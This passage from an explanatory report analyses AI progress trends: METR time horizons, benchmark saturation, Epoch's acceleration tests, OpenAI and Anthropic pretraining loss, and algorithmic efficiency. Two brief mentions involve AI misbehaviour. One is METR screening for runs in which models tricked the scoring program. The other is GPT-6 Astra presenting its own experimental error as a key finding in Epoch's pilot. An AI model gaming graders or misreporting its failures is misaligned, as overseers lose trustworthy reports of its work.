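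The improvement lasted only weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of roughly 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a corrected central estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The interval is lopsided because these successes rule out a short horizon, but only failures on still longer tasks could rule out a very long one, and the suite had few tasks long enough.

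With so little data at the top of the range, the estimates became sensitive to details that should hardly matter. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The estimate fell because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

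The long-run trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with various assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each rerun, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that can't be tested without more data.

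In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of results, but could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. The page gained a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and none exceeded 30 hours. A percentage score would have gone flat at this point, but a fitted horizon becomes erratic, and a model that completed every task would get an infinite one.

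*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November with longer and harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure can't be combined with the 16 hours from May to calculate a growth rate, because the two come from different sets of tasks. Doing so would imply a doubling time of more than eight months, whereas Kinniment and colleagues estimate about 3.6 months. The new figure also doesn't settle Cotra's guess in March that horizons on tasks like the old ones would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

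### Is saturation a sign of progress?

People who take saturated tests as proof that AI is advancing fast are right that models have improved a lot. On a sound test with a slope of 1, a model must gain almost three units of ability to climb from 50% to 95%, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that scores converging near the ceiling of a valid test may show real mastery. A saturated test therefore gives a minimum for how much models have improved at one skill, but it doesn't show how fast they improved after reaching the ceiling or how good they are at anything else.

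Skills that benchmarks don't measure can lag far behind those they do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes results from METR's November tasks, some of which call for judgement. The models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. If transformative AI needs these skills, forecasters should bring its expected date forward by less than saturated coding and mathematics scores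 alone would justify.

The speed at which new tests saturate is harder to interpret. With a = 1, going from 10% to 95% takes 5.1 units of ability; with a = 2, it takes 2.6. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard can therefore saturate in half the time at the same pace of progress. Developers also choose how hard a benchmark is at release. METR says that it, like most developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If every developer hit that target, benchmarks would last one or two years whether AI was advancing quickly or slowly. Ho and colleagues similarly warn against inferring an acceleration from several benchmarks saturating in quick succession.

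Little systematic data exists on how long benchmarks last. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The small difference is weak evidence that new tests saturate sooner after release than old ones did, because it isn't statistically significant and comes from a single snapshot that doesn't show when any of them saturated. The sample also leans towards benchmarks that developers kept reporting, so it may be missing tests that everyone abandoned early.

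A test that saturates sooner than its makers expected is better evidence of fast progress, because their expectation already allows for how hard they made it. The AI Index reports that evaluations meant to last for years were saturated within months. A forecaster who had shared the makers' expectations has reason to shift their timeline somewhat earlier. The evidence would be stronger if developers published a predicted saturation date with each new benchmark, so that others could count how often benchmarks saturate earlier or later than predicted.

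## Trends in measured capability

Researchers can measure absolute capability growth by plotting models' scores against their release dates, provided the best models still score below the scale's maximum. A straight line means a constant pace, and a slowdown would make the line less steep. The two most widely used scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Both trends have become steeper since 2023.

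### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for changes in the rate of progress: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure over time.

| Curve | Form | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
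| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | At most one change, at a date the data select |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a speed that depends on p |
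| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, an exponential curve for that measure means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can almost always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. The researchers used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well each curve predicted scores that were not used to fit it. For the capabilities index, they first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months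 ahead.

They also removed observations to check whether a single unusual AI model determined which curve ranked first. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, they prepared the data in four different ways, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictor across those three was a curve that fits separate trends to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and reasoning models' scores have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. On any single measure, though, several other upward-bending curves predicted scores nearly as well. The test therefore gives strong evidence of an acceleration but can't determine the current growth rate.

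The best-fitting curves also imply different futures. A reasoning split implies a single change in the rate of growth, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability on a particular date. Later scores offer a rough check. Epoch's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which was out by October 2026. Scores therefore rose 20 points in just under 14 months, then 16 points in at most 15. Three models are too few to establish a change of pace, but their scores show no sign of the ever-faster growth that a hyperbola implies.

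WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which would mean that the acceleration covers only the skills that laboratories have trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration on this test too.

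Epoch's main caveat is that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, which are easy to use for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Because the three measures overlap, they are also not independent evidence of faster progress.

### How METR estimates the doubling time

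METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR checks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, then fits the success curve that gives the horizon.

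A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Fithian notes, release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the result.

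*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. METR's later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter.

| Published | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
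| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10× |

Some of the difference between the first two rows comes from the choice of period, because the March 2025 figure averages over six years, most of them before reasoning models existed. Some comes from the January revision of the task suite, and METR (2026) attributed part of the change in individual models' horizons to random noise in the runs. A fair reading is that the pace picked up around 2024 and that Kinniment and colleagues' November figure found it still fast two years later. The two rows don't show that progress doubled in speed between March 2025 and November 2026.

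### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. For example, METR's averages leave out people who failed a task, who would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed.

Errors that grow with task length change the slope, because recent models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. Most of the human times in METR's November suite are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Suppose the estimators set the longest tasks at twice their true length and got the short ones right. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 5.6 doublings over 20 months. One of those doublings would come from the error, so the true doubling time would be about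 4.4 months, still much shorter than seven. To produce the whole difference between 3.6 and seven months, the estimators would have to set the longest tasks at about six times their true length.

The use of human time as the unit is less of a concern. Fithian also estimated each model's ability from which tasks it completed, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. This supports the trend over the range of tasks METR has used, but human time may relate to difficulty differently for longer tasks.

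### Half the time or four times in five

The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed two METR figures for GPT-5: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and one of 25 minutes at 80%. The gap follows from METR's success curve, with its 50% horizon h and slope β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so:

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.8. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. Models then reach any given task length at 80% reliability 2.5 doublings later than at 50%, which is about 17 months on the old trend and nine on the new one. METR reports that the 50% and 80% trends are in fact very similar.

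Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. On the same curve, GPT-5's horizon at 99% reliability would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The reliability level therefore matters a great deal for deciding when AI can do a job unsupervised, but very little for judging whether progress is slowing. This would change if newer models had flatter curves, because the 80% horizon would then grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. A forecaster who tracked only the 50% horizon would miss the slower growth.

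### The choice of tasks

METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times on them know no more about the project than a new employee would, so someone familiar with the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It found that models did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

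The choice of tasks can change which model comes first. In Lee's breakdown of the Epoch index by subject, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A gap of two or three points between leading models is therefore weak evidence about which is better at a particular job. Gains of 15 or 20 points between generations are much less sensitive to the mix of tests.

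### Work that no program can grade

Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. If recent progress depends on automatic scoring, capability should improve more slowly on these tasks.

In METR's November update, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks with checkable answers. They did less well on tasks that required judgement, but visibly improved at one of them, designing AI evaluations. Although METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

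This is good evidence that models lag at judgement, but it can't show how fast they are catching up. METR had only a few judgement tasks, and verbal grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it might take a small improvement or a very large one.

Epoch AI tested AI on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output against the standard it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

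The remaining 35% also included some of the hardest parts of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. To catch that mistake, a person would need to understand the experiment about as well as the person who designed it.

Hong's November round tested newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

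These results may understate progress. The number of tasks that meet the standard stayed at zero, but that count doesn't capture partial improvement. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points from one release to the next, while OpenAI's didn't change. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the average down and hides progress, much as saturation does at the top of an ordinary test.

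Neither test has a long enough record to show a trend. Both show a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing a job, and Naam also finds this gap in data from OpenAI and Google. But neither test gives forecasters reason to think that progress is slowing.

### Will the trend last?

A fitted line describes models that already exist. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, but found no sign of levelling off in the data. Without that sign, tiny differences in the early points can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data show that models haven't visibly approached a ceiling, but they can't establish that it is far away.

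The cause of the acceleration would be a better guide, but the trend alone isn't enough to identify it. Epoch points out that within a few months, developers began using more inference compute, using more reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes have limited room to grow. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a laboratory's training compute, its share can grow at most 100-fold. After that, it can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total training compute. Progress that came from this shift should then slow down.

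Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case the pace could keep rising. A capability trend looks much the same under either explanation for a while, and outsiders need access to a laboratory to tell the two apart. METR obtained such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's November figure shows no return to the seven-month pace, which is some evidence against an early end to the boost from reinforcement learning. But a fitted trend line is slow to show a change in pace. Suppose leading models appear at regular intervals over two years, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for the first 18 months and every seven months for the last six. A line fitted to the whole period would give a doubling time of about 3.9 months. Progress would have fallen to about half its former speed, yet the estimate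 would have changed by less than 10%, no more than it can change with reasonable choices in the analysis. Comparing the newest models with what the earlier trend predicted for them is a better way to detect a slowdown, though a clear answer is likely to take several releases.

### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a milestone needs a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Public models reach 27 hours on METR's November tasks, so the milestone is 6.2 doublings away. Reaching it would take 3.6 years if the horizon doubles every seven months and 1.9 years if it doubles every 3.6 months.

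If the milestone also depends on work at which horizons are 100 times shorter than in software, about the largest gap METR found for using a computer by sight, it requires another 6.6 doublings. The wait is then 3.9 years if this work improves as fast as software does, or about 7.5 years if it improves only at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. In the slower case, the faster trend in software doesn't affect the date.

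The growth rate on tasks that are hard to check matters more to a long-range forecast than a more precise estimate of METR's headline figure, but nobody has measured it well. Until someone does, the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a strong reason to expect the automation of coding sooner, but a weaker reason to expect transformative AI sooner. How much weaker depends on how far transformative AI requires judgement as well as code.

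## Pretraining loss and the claim that scaling hit a wall

A capability index measures a finished model, so it combines the effects of everything a laboratory did to build it. Pretraining loss measures only the first and largest stage of training. The best-known claim of an AI slowdown, that scaling had hit a wall in late 2024, was about this stage. Outsiders had no data to check the claim at the time, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some data two years later.

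### The reports of late 2024

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of the industry expected larger models to keep producing better results. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery.

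About a month later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead, because the change of mood was based on very little new information. They expected that using more computation to run models could bring rapid gains in the short term, though unevenly across domains. They also argued that product development and adoption limit AI's economic impact far more than capability does. Their advice to wait and their forecast of uneven gains have held up well. Their claim that industry leaders were not much better informed than anyone else looks weaker now, since OpenAI had loss measurements that nobody outside the company could see.

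Others took the claim of a wall more seriously. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" just as governments were drafting laws that assumed it was the way forward. After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt also thought that returns from pretraining had weakened and that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model.

The claim that scaling hit a wall could mean that loss began falling more slowly than expected given the added compute, that loss fell as expected but the resulting models disappointed people, or that the next step cost too much. These have different consequences for a forecast, and telling them apart requires the loss figures.

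### How log-perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, researchers take text the model hasn't trained on and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token.

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The version below counts each word as one token and uses invented probabilities for two models.

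| Next word | Model A's probability | Negative log | Model B's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 2.00 | | 1.54 |

A lower log-perplexity is better. Raising e to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is 7.4 for model A and 4.6 for model B. On average, model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely words.

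Loss can't reach zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer could have given a variable a different name. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so a flat loss curve might mean that models are close to it.

Loss also falls more slowly as compute grows, even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding startup Magic, reports loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. On a private code repository, three successive tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. A laboratory that stopped adding compute would therefore see its loss flatten, even without hitting a technical limit, unless its algorithms or data improved.

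### OpenAI's thirteen base models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's measurements, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on development. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, so progress in pretraining is key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI tested 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

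overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each into the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Reached in 2026 | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
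| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit.

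The ratio is uncertain partly because the earlier decline wasn't steady. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fit starting at GPT-4 would probably give a flatter pre-2026 line and a ratio well above seven. Loss clearly fell much faster in 2026, but the exact multiple isn't reliable.

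GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception in the years when loss stayed flat. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. More compute could evidently still lower loss in early 2025, but the loss of OpenAI's next models went back to about GPT-4's level. This suggests that cost or engineering trouble held OpenAI back, rather than a limit on how low loss could go.

### What one company's code can measure

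A fixed, private test set suits comparisons between one company's models because its contents are unlikely to leak and models can't exhaust it as they can benchmark tasks. But OpenAI concedes that this one is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o may have introduced an error. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a log-perplexity of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model would score 0.96. At the rate before 2026, log-perplexity took more than two years to fall by that difference of 0.05. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the curve could hide real progress between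 GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the slow years look slower than they were, but this wouldn't produce a sudden improvement in 2026.

Testing only on code could make an improvement look more general than it is. Raschka says laboratories adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things, to improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on history or medicine. Results on a few other kinds of text would show whether the improvement was general.

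### Flat loss and rising capability

Capability rose quickly in the years when pretraining loss was flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch's capability scale and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

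The same pattern holds for the industry's best models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend in the Epoch index ironically began in 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall.

Log-perplexity misses these gains because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It also leaves no room for reasoning, since a base model has to give a probability for the next token immediately, whereas o3 can reason for pages before it answers. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI itself makes the point that written-out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

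The wall claim was roughly right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but wrong about overall AI progress. A forecaster who heard in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled, and therefore predicted a later date for transformative AI, would have updated in the wrong direction. Patel and Han (2026) similarly argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that whether pretraining speeds up or slows down isn't the main question for overall AI progress, because so many of the recent gains came from elsewhere.

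A longer stall could still have mattered. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and later training as the stage that lets it use that knowledge. In 2025, Greenblatt thought progress might slow because reinforcement learning on a fixed pretrained model could run into diminishing returns. OpenAI's loss began to fall again before anyone could find out how much reinforcement learning could improve models without better pretraining.

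### A break in one curve but not the other

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. Loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching trend break in the Epoch index or in its own METR Capability Index. A few individual scores fit that finding. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 152, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 by October 2026, a gain of 14 points in under eleven months. That is close to the pace of the previous two years.

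This is puzzling if better prediction makes models more intelligent, as METR thinks it probably does to some extent. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons more productively can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better. Both indices allow long outputs, so scores depend on both prediction and the use of output tokens. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

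Suppose that better prediction from pretraining added 2 points to an index in 2025 and 10 points in 2026, while better reasoning added 15 points and then 7. The index would rise by 17 points in both years, which would hide the fivefold increase in pretraining's contribution.

METR offers this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same problems with a strict limit on output. If METR is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss curve more closely than the published indices do. If they don't, loss on OpenAI's held-out code may just be a poor guide to general ability.

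### Backlog or lasting acceleration?

The cause of the break matters more for forecasting than its size. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break came mostly from a backlog. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Around March 2026, when METR's fitted line bends, OpenAI solved the problem and used the accumulated improvements and chips all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from that time, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time to increase scale further.

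gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism is fair. A backlog explains both the flat years and the sudden fall, and it doesn't require research itself to have become any faster.

Others expect the faster pace to last. Don't Worry About the Vase takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep doing so. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027 and, according to Lorica, expects AI to contribute to them. If AI systems caused some of the 2026 improvement, the pace could increase further as they get better at research.

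Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help explain why they fell. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI mostly caught up on compute. If they lie well below it, better algorithms or data explain much of the improvement, though the chart wouldn't show whether people or AI systems found them.

### Anthropic's curve

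Anthropic's data offer another check on the backlog explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it alone. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic produced big gains on the Epoch index but almost no change in loss.

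The two companies' figures come from different datasets, so they can't show whose base models are better, but the shapes of the curves are easier to compare. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. Anthropic was one of the three companies in the 2024 reports. If its pretraining never stalled, the wall was largely OpenAI's own problem, and gw's account becomes more likely.

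The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), split the Epoch index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. The data are sparse, but in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI had both the flatter loss curve and the earlier jump in capability, so loss was a poor guide to which company was advancing faster.

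### From loss to a date

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, which is 0.06 to 0.08 below the 0.76 reached by November 2026. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months. If the 2026 gains came from a backlog, the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide. Log-perplexity fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the same drop would take one and a half to two years.

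However, nobody knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's range is an expert's guess based on a handful of past models, and it doesn't correspond to any definition of transformative AI.

The loss data are good evidence against a permanent wall in pretraining, so a forecaster who still expected one should move their dates for transformative AI earlier. Forecasters who already relied on capability trends have less reason to update, because those trends include pretraining's contribution. They learn mainly that pretraining and reinforcement learning can each improve while the other does not, so a stall in either one is weaker evidence of a general slowdown.

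## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how well a laboratory uses its compute. A falling loss curve doesn't isolate this, because loss also falls when a laboratory uses more compute. Researchers outside the laboratories have estimated the growth of algorithmic efficiency from public records of past models and by retraining old designs. Their central estimates run from about 1.6× to about 60× a year. Some of this spread is error, and some is because the researchers are measuring different things.

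### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the largest training runs, and so the capability of the best models.

Suppose a laboratory trains a record-setting model with 10^26 operations, and a year later a rival matches it with a twentieth as many. Better training methods account for a factor of 2.5, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, accounts for the remaining factor of 8. Catch-up progress is then 20× a year. Frontier progress is only 2.5× a year, because a laboratory trying to beat the record has no stronger model to distill. If it uses another 10^26 operations, its better methods make the run equivalent to one of 2.5 × 10^26 operations with the old methods. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues,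 where GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5, a 20-fold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.5 units and a 2.5-fold increase by about 0.15.

In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives DistilBERT as an example of how powerful distillation can be in practice. It kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, for 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation therefore made catching up to BERT 33 times more compute-efficient, but it did not make surpassing BERT any easier.

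Frontier progress matters more for the date of transformative AI, while catch-up progress matters more for how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. If training a model that can help build a bioweapon takes 10^26 operations today, someone with a hundredth of that compute could train an equally capable model in about four years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or in 18 months if it improves 20× a year. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well old methods would have done with today's compute, and hardly anyone uses that much compute on old methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separately estimates that the efficiency of running a finished model is improving about 3× a year.

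### The regression on 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted an equation for pretraining loss:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms represent how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data, and each grows by a fixed percentage per calendar year. If only q_N doubles, a model needs half as many parameters to reach the same loss.

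Epoch AI reports that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×). A later calculation with updated data produced the same central estimate but a wider interval, between 1.5× and 64×.

The equation uses the same q for every laboratory in a given year, although some laboratories have better methods than others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the result. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods need less data, models trained on little data perform surprisingly well, so the regression underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If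 laboratories with better methods use more data, the regression attributes too little to the passage of time.

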